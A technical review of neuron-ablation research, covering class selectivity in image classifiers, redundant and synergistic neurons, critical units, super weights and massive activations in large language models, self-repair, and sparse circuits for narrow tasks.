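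Dropout protected digit classifiers trained on random labels against ablation only up to about the fraction of neurons it had switched off in training. Beyond that fraction, the classifiers deteriorated quickly. A network can withstand that much ablation by making just enough copies of each piece of information. Batch normalisation made networks more robust across the whole range of ablation.

They then asked which units mattered, using an index of class selectivity. If a is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the other classes, the index is

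(a − b)/(a + b)

A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only for cats scores 1. The index measures only the variation between classes. Unlike variance, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations, because it divides by a + b.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. Mutual information between a unit and the class gave similar results, which rules out the explanation that the selectivity index just misses units with information about several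 classes.

### Small overall effects, large effects on single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. In the last convolutional layer of their classifier of 365 kinds of place, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

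The largest drop over 365 classes will always look fairly big, because each class had only 200 test images and some drops happen by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one direction, and rotated back, which removes a mixture of all the units. The largest class drops were smaller for these random directions than for real units, so the specialisation is a property of the individual units.

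Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both effects. A simple classifier trained on other networks also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class removing the unit would damage most. The classifier was usually wrong, but its 38% accuracy was far better than guessing among 365 classes.

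Removing groups of units had much larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more active a unit was for a target class than for others) and by average activation over all images. They then removed each group and measured how far the right class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. Removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active did by far the most damage. In one layer, it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly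 300 places on photographs of bookcases. They found the same group most damaging in three other networks, though less distinctly in two of them.

Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed this pattern because they considered only selectivity. But Hayne's group set the removed activations to zero, which does more damage for units with large mean activations, whether or not those units carry any information. Repeating the experiment with activations replaced by their means would show how much of the pattern is due to setting them to zero.

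They also trained classifiers to recognise the target class from each group's activations. The classifiers worked well on units that were much less active for the target class than for other classes, yet removing those units did not affect the network's ability to identify the target class.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in a general-purpose audio model, removing neurons specific to certain emotions in speech lowered accuracy on anger and happiness, while random removals had smaller and more scattered effects. Removing neurons specific to musical genres raised accuracy for country and pop, apparently because the model had relied on those neurons too much.

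### Variability and information, within and across layers

Amjad and colleagues tested a measure of variability directly. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, on small pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts for each setting. For most results they reduced every activation to one bit, which for a ReLU neuron records whether it is on or off. From these bits they calculated three scores:

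- the entropy of the neuron's output, which measures how much it varies;
- the mutual information between its output and the class;
- KL selectivity, which is the largest KL divergence, over all classes, of the neuron's distribution for that class from its overall distribution.

When each activation is reduced to one bit, on or off, entropy ranks neurons in the same order as the variance of that bit. Both are highest for a neuron that is on for half of the images and fall symmetrically as that fraction moves toward zero or one. Entropy therefore reflects the part of activation variance that depends on how often a neuron fires, but not how strongly it fires.

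The other two scores, mutual information and KL selectivity, also differ. A neuron that is on for every image of one class out of ten and off for all the others has only 0.47 bits of mutual information with the class, but its KL selectivity is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because it identifies that class perfectly.

Amjad and colleagues first ranked all the hidden neurons of a digit classifier together. Removing the neurons whose outputs varied least (measured by entropy), or those with the lowest mutual information, did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was mild in ReLU networks trained with weight decay and severe in those trained with dropout.

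Ranking the neurons within each layer separately reversed the result. In ReLU networks, removing neurons with low mutual information generally did less damage than random removal, and removing those with high mutual information did more. KL selectivity mostly gave the same result, although removing the least selective neurons from the second layer of the clothing classifier did more damage than random removal. Entropy showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

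This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when one combines the groups. A made-up example with six neurons shows how it works:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
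| F | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing neurons with more information about the class does more damage, but across all six neurons the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.54. Real networks can have this structure because neurons in the first layer detect general features, which individually carry little information about the class, and neurons in the second combine them into features specific to a class. The second layer also has more redundancy, so losing one of its neurons does less harm. In the networks trained with dropout, nearly all the neurons with the lowest mutual information were in the first layer. Removing neurons in order of mutual information, lowest first, therefore removed almost the whole first layer and left the second with almost no input.

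Such scores are best compared only within a layer. This probably applies to activation variance too, and it supports An and colleagues' decision to standardise FLAP's scores within each layer.

The paradox can't be the whole explanation for the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues, although Amjad and colleagues present it as the resolution. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations layer by layer in their convolutional networks, and still found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Most of those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear link between their scores and robustness in networks trained with it either. The relationship was also very weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

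The effect of removing neurons also varied between layers. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had a negligible effect, so any score that detects inactive neurons would do well there. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to destroy performance, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, which is a sign of heavy redundancy.

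### Two neurons that share an answer

The scores fail for redundant and synergistic neurons even within a layer. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of neurons, which we can turn into small networks. Each neuron outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and the right answer is also 0 or 1.

In the first pair, both neurons equal the right answer. The network answers 1 if t₁ + t₂ − 0.75 is positive. If we fix t₁ at zero, the sum is −0.75 when the right answer is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1, so the network is still always right. If we fix both neurons, the network gives the same answer every time and is right half the time.

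In the second pair, the neurons are independent and the right answer is their exclusive-or (XOR), as in the earlier example of synergy. The next layer computes it as |t₁ − t₂|, which takes two ReLU neurons. If we fix t₁ at zero, the output is t₂, which is right half the time. Fixing t₂ at zero as well makes the output always 0, which is also right half the time.

| | Duplicates | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
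| Activation variance of each neuron | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Information about the answer, each neuron alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the answer, both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy after removing either neuron | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy after removing both | 50% | 50% |

Variance doesn't distinguish the duplicate pair from the exclusive-or pair. Mutual information ranks the duplicates higher, even though removing a single neuron does more damage in the exclusive-or pair. Single removals miss the duplicates, so only a comparison of single and joint removals shows how the neurons in each pair work together. Removing one duplicate loses no points, but removing both loses 50. Removing either exclusive-or neuron loses 50 points, and removing both still loses only 50.

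If removing two neurons together causes a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, as with the pairs that Meyes and colleagues removed, that doesn't prove the neurons are redundant. Removing a neuron can also cause errors even when another neuron carries the same information. In the first toy network, setting h₁ to zero caused two errors although its copy was intact. Amjad and colleagues say that adjusting the outgoing weights lets one duplicate replace the other, but ablation leaves those weights unchanged.

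Cumulative ablation by mutual information handles the duplicates reasonably well, because both neurons score highly and removing the top scorers first takes out both, which reveals the damage. It fails for exclusive-or, where both neurons score zero, so a pruning method would discard them among the first. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets. Amjad and colleagues suggest splitting the information in a layer into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, so that a neuron with only redundant information would get a low score.

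### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It doesn't show whether the network had to learn that kind of neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They calculated the average selectivity index S over all the feature maps and added it to the loss:

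loss = classification loss − αS

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

In ResNet-18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was under about 0.10. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest positive α tested for ResNet-18.

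The penalty might only move selectivity from single feature maps to combinations of them, much as u and v together did what h₁ and h₃ had done. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of feature maps. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity changed little. In most of the network, the penalty had therefore reduced selectivity rather than just moving it.

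This is good evidence that training can produce image classifiers that don't need highly class-selective neurons. But a network trained without the penalty may still depend on its selective neurons. Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

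The same experiment would be hard to do for activation variance, because a ReLU network could reduce a variance penalty just by rescaling its neurons.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet to explain why networks learn class-selective neurons if these neurons are unnecessary. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

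Removing the most selective feature maps from the early and intermediate layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, but it did less damage than removing random ones throughout training. In the last group of layers, removing selective feature maps always did more damage than random removal. Selective feature maps would be expected to matter there, since these layers come just before the classification output.

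Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and intermediate layers at different times in training, with α = −20. Applying it from the start lowered the final accuracy considerably. Starting one to five epochs later had little effect on accuracy, even though the penalty was far stronger than the one that had ruined Leavitt and Morcos's networks. When they applied it from the start and removed it after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

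They suggest that selective neurons in the early layers give the network a crude way to classify images before it has learned a better one, and that those in the finished network are left over from this stage. Such a neuron could have been essential during training but dispensable afterwards, and ablating it in the finished network would show only that it is dispensable now.

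## What removing neurons shows in language models

Removing a typical neuron from a language model changes the loss too little to measure. But setting a few particular units to zero leaves the model unable to write a sentence. Other neurons have a large effect on one narrow task and almost none on average.

### The typical neuron

Mishra ablated hidden neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra used school mathematics problems and measured the loss on the words of the reasoning. The median absolute change in loss from ablating one neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

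To find the smallest change the experiment could detect, Mishra perturbed the model by amounts no larger than rounding errors. The model stores numbers to only two or three significant digits, and these tiny perturbations shifted the loss by about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The typical neuron's effect is a quarter of that, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

An effect below the floor isn't necessarily zero. If each of the 250,880 neurons lowered the loss by 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the effects added up, removing them all would raise the loss by about 6, which would multiply the model's perplexity by about 400.

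Mishra also used a split-half test, which ranks the same neurons by importance on each half of the data and compares the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 is the value expected by chance.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups it stayed above 0.8. Mishra therefore recommends measuring importance only for groups of about 100 neurons or more.

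There is probably nothing special about the number 100. Suppose that every measurement has an error with standard deviation e, and that the true effects of single neurons are independent with standard deviation s. The effect of a group of G neurons then has variance Gs², while the error stays the same, so the expected correlation between halves is

Gs² / (Gs² + e²)

Choosing s and e to match 0.781 at 100 neurons gives 0.52 at 30 neurons and 0.03 at one. Mishra found roughly the same pattern, except for the negative value at 3 neurons. More precise arithmetic or more text should reduce the error, so smaller groups would be enough.

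### Why single effects don't add up

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the change in loss from ablating the whole group with the sum of the changes from ablating each neuron separately. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was also smaller, with a median of about a tenth of the size of the sum.

Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. Interactions could produce this pattern, because removing either of two neurons alone can slightly lower the loss even when removing both raises it. Measurement error could also produce it, because each single-neuron effect is a difference from the same intact-model loss. If rounding made that loss 0.00002 too high, each single-neuron effect would be 0.00002 too low and the sum of 100 of them 0.002 too low, while the group effect would be off by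 only 0.00002. A shared error like this would also explain why all 50 sums had the same sign. The result is a good reason not to add up single-neuron measurements, but it doesn't prove that the true effects cancel.

Even so, some neurons matter much more than others. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores raised the loss by 0.70, whereas ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. A noisy ranking can therefore identify many of the important neurons, even if it is unreliable for any particular one. The gradient-based estimate Mishra used for neurons had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation, too low to pass the check Mishra had set.

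The effects of removing larger parts of the model are easier to measure. Removing one attention head lowered the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 60.4% to 2.6%. When three random heads from early layers were removed one at a time, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points for the first, fell by 3.2 for the second and rose by 4.6 for the third. Mishra treats this result as preliminary, partly because three heads are too few for a comparison.

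Which heads seem unimportant also depends on the outcome measured. The model has usually stated its final answer in the reasoning before giving it, so the loss on the answer is only 0.00065, which leaves little to measure. Mishra removed the 40 least important heads, judged either by the loss on the answer or by the loss on the reasoning. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower when the loss on the answer was used.

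All the neuron results come from one family of models and one kind of task. The effect of removing a single neuron may be even harder to measure in a larger model, where each neuron is a smaller part of the whole, but Mishra's experiments don't test this.

### A handful of critical units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys a model:

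1. They ran a 30-token passage through the model, then ran it 100 more times with strong random noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens.
2. They scored each unit by the average absolute difference between its activation on the clean passage and on the noisy ones.
3. They set units to zero one after another, starting with the highest score, until the perplexity had risen tenfold.

The score in the second step measures variability. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, the score is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. But this variation comes from artificial noise, whereas activation variance usually measures variation across ordinary texts.

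Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and removing between 3 and 45 units was enough to destroy each one. The perplexities here are for encyclopedia text.

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
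| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

For a given model, the method picked out the same units from any passage longer than 10 tokens, whatever its language. In three of the largest models, removing these units reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero. Ranking units by activation or gradient size worked much less well, and removing up to 1,000 units chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly.

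Mishra also studied the fifth model in the table. The two results are compatible, since the median effect of 250,880 neurons doesn't show the effect of the 23 most extreme units. The two studies also count different things as neurons. Qin's figures imply about 109 million "neurons" in this model, over 400 times as many as Mishra's. Most of the critical ones are outputs of the down-projection, the table of outgoing weights called V in the notation above. Each of these outputs is a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons in a layer, not the activation of one neuron.

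Qin and colleagues also masked units in the two tables of weights that feed the hidden neurons. Setting a unit to zero there does silence a single neuron. This did much less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the 10 highest-scoring units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, and masking 1,000 raised it to 498. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking 10 raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6.

Removing units one at a time would not have identified the critical ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any one of the four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The four separate effects on loss add up to 0.09, but the joint effect is 11.4. Qin and colleagues call this cooperation, though it could equally be redundancy, in which any one of the four units is enough to keep the model working. Similarly, when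 a larger model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% after the removal of one critical unit, 46% after two and 0.0005% after all three.

A follow-up, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), reports the same collapse in the language part of models that also process images. In a component that connects images to text, masking 70 of 9,216 neurons made descriptions of dogs fit the pictures 30% less well, but perplexity rose only from 1.75 to 4.40. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many alternative blocks of neurons, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small number of these blocks play a pivotal role. Larger groups of ordinary neurons matter too. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues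 (2025) set the top 1% of the neurons active on medical text to zero, and performance on medical benchmarks fell by 20%. It fell by 62.6% when they did the same to the top 5%.

### Massive activations

Many of the critical units may be important because of massive activations, a few enormous values in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values they examined at a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. They always appeared at the same two coordinates of the residual stream, and only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. These coordinates, like the large ones in the section on gradient noise, are not strictly neurons.

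Sun and colleagues replaced these values at the layer where they first appear:

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations to be large, but doesn't need them to vary. They work like the bias c, a constant that the next layer can use.

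Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their size. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, or 5.5% of the mean. An ordinary activation had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the massive activation is about 220,000 times as high, so a ranking by variance would put it far ahead, even though replacing it with its mean has no measurable effect. The activation matters because of its mean, which accounts for 99.7% of the squared error from setting it to zero.

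Variance also depends on which tokens are included in the calculation. Suppose a dimension of the residual stream has a value of 2,557 on the first token of a 4,096-token text and about zero on the rest. Its variance is large if the first token is included and close to zero if it is left out.

| Tokens included | Mean | Variance | Effect of replacing with this mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens of many texts | 2,557 | About 19,900 | Keeps the massive activation |
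| All tokens | 0.62 | About 1,600 | Removes almost all of it |

The mean of a massive activation over all tokens is so close to zero that replacing the activation with this mean should do about as much damage as setting it to zero. High variance over all tokens does identify an indispensable activation here, because it reflects the difference between the first token and the others. Mean replacement is harmless only if one calculates the mean separately for the kind of token that carries the massive activation. The same caution applies to variance-based pruning methods such as FLAP.

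Massive activations seem to be useful because an attention head divides its attention among the tokens available to it in shares that must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant. The massive activations draw most of the attention to the tokens that carry them, so the head can give little to the others. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constants in the attention layers for this purpose, the models did not develop massive activations.

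Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations also protect a model against small changes to its input. A very large constant in a ReLU neuron's input can keep its weighted sum far from zero, so small changes are less likely to switch the neuron on or off. They zeroed the four largest activations in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, which cut its accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. The share of its predictions that stayed the same under small adversarial perturbations fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations left accuracy at 63.7% and the share at 57.3%. If they are right, a constant of the same size should protect the model just as well, which could be tested by replacing the largest activations with their means.

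Other papers from 2026 also suggest that these values serve a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the massive activations reappeared inside that channel. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), tokens with massive activations keep almost the same internal state across layers and inputs. But making that state less rigid improved performance on several tasks, so the near-constancy may have drawbacks. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the onset of massive activations to a single entry in the input to one block of hidden neurons. The entry's position is fixed in each model, and the massive activations appear when its value passes a threshold.

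Qin and colleagues argue that their critical units are not merely outliers in scale, because removing them caused the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding as the cause, but removing a massive activation would also cause a collapse at all three levels. Replacing the critical units with their means on each kind of token would show whether the model depends on their variation or only on a constant.

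### Single weights that can ruin a model

A massive activation can depend largely on one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

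This super weight connects hidden neuron 7,003 in an early layer to position 3,968 of the residual stream. The neuron's activation is already large, and the weight amplifies it into a massive activation that later layers receive. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for an early layer whose down-projection has a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight's row and column.

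A super weight is one of a hidden neuron's outgoing weights, so silencing the neuron would remove the same signal. Removing that single neuron should therefore do enormous damage, unlike removing the typical neuron in Mishra's work. Neither the spread of the weights nor a search for the largest ones would identify it.

The massive activation explains only part of the damage. Removing the super weight reduced that activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects all the other tokens. Without it, the model gave far more probability to common words and punctuation, and the probability of a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most likely next word was "the", at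 9.0%.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models using the published positions, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-1B, they also found nine weights that produced the largest spikes on each of 1,000 texts. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because size is the wrong way to find them. Qin and colleagues found sets of four critical units in two of these models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

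Subramanian and colleagues then trained only the 4,096 weights they had identified as super weights by their size. OLMo-1B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training the same number of random weights in the same tables instead raised accuracy to 64.2%. The weights whose removal harms a model most may therefore be poor choices for training on their own.

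### When later layers compensate

A small ablation effect can also be misleading because later parts of the model may make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. The best-known example is the name-completion task that Munigety also used. Three attention heads supply most of the answer, and the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. The paper finds such backups by ablating each other component with and without the three heads in place, and looking for components whose effect is larger when the three heads are missing.

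*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same phenomenon for whole attention layers. It occurs even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be its only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the correct next token's logit, which is the score the model turns into a probability. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have repaired the remaining 0.3.

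Some of this repair comes from the final LayerNorm, through which entropy neurons also act. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor falls from S to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

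In another mechanism, later neurons partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary from one text to another. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

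Neither mechanism has to be a reaction to damage, although the word "repair" suggests one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that ablation reduces it. On this account, zero, mean and random replacement differ in how much they reduce it. In the example above, if the head normally adds 2, its net contribution is 0.6. Setting its output to zero lowers the logit by 0.6, while replacing the output with a mean of 1 lowers the logit by 0.3.

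Self-repair is usually incomplete, but it varies so much that the model sometimes does better without the head. So if removing a component has little effect, the component may do little, or it may do a lot and other parts compensate for its loss. By the definition of importance used here, it is unimportant in both cases. But in the second case it still contributes to the intact model's answer, and it could become essential if its backups were removed.

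### Small circuits for single tasks

On a narrow task, a few hundred neurons can account for almost everything the hidden layers contribute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 hidden neurons. A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

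They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". The outcome m was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. Each neuron's score was

(activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × (gradient of m with respect to the activation)

Like activation variance, the first factor measures variation, but only the variation that comes with the change of subject. The second measures how much the outcome depends on the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore scores zero if its activation varies only for unrelated reasons, is large but constant, or varies without affecting the verb.

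An ordinary gradient describes only very small changes, so it can misestimate the effect of removing a neuron, whose influence passes through many nonlinear steps. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. It treats the attention pattern, the divisor in the normalisation layers and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals.

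They chose the neurons with the highest scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence patterns. The test has two parts:

- Faithfulness: they replaced all the other hidden neurons with their means and measured how much of the outcome remained.
- Completeness: they replaced the chosen neurons instead and measured how much of the outcome the others could produce.

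Faithfulness and completeness both run from 0, for a model with all hidden neurons replaced, to 1, for the intact model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the right verb leads the wrong one by 4.0 in the intact model and by 0.5 with every hidden neuron replaced. If it leads by 3.9 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is (3.9 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.97. If it leads by 0.6 with only the circuit replaced, the same formula gives a completeness of 0.03.

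With about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, both scores were nearly perfect. The completeness test also checks for one form of compensation, because backups among the remaining neurons would have kept the score well above zero.

These tests are of whole groups, so, as with the ablation of Rosetta Neurons, a good result doesn't mean that every neuron in the group matters. But Arora and colleagues found a single neuron with a large effect. They gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

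The average effect of removing a neuron like this can still be below Mishra's measurement floor. Suppose removing it raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in 50,000 and has no effect elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.00001, a tenth of the floor. On a test made up only of such tokens, the rise is 0.5, or 5,000 times the floor. Arora and colleagues measure the outcome where the verb appears, while Mishra averages over all the words in a chain of reasoning. Arora and colleagues also look for the most influential neurons, and 200 neurons out of 458,752 is 0.04%, far too few to affect the median.

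The logit difference is also more sensitive than the loss. If only two verbs are plausible and the correct one's logit is 8 higher, reducing that gap to 7 raises the loss by just 0.0006. A neuron can therefore contribute clearly to the logit difference while having little effect on the loss.

A broad task such as reasoning may not have its own small circuit. Mishra looked for reasoning-specific neurons by taking each neuron's importance on reasoning text and subtracting its importance on comparable text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1% by this measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while ablating the neurons with the highest overall importance raised it by 0.70. The neurons most important for reasoning were largely important in general.
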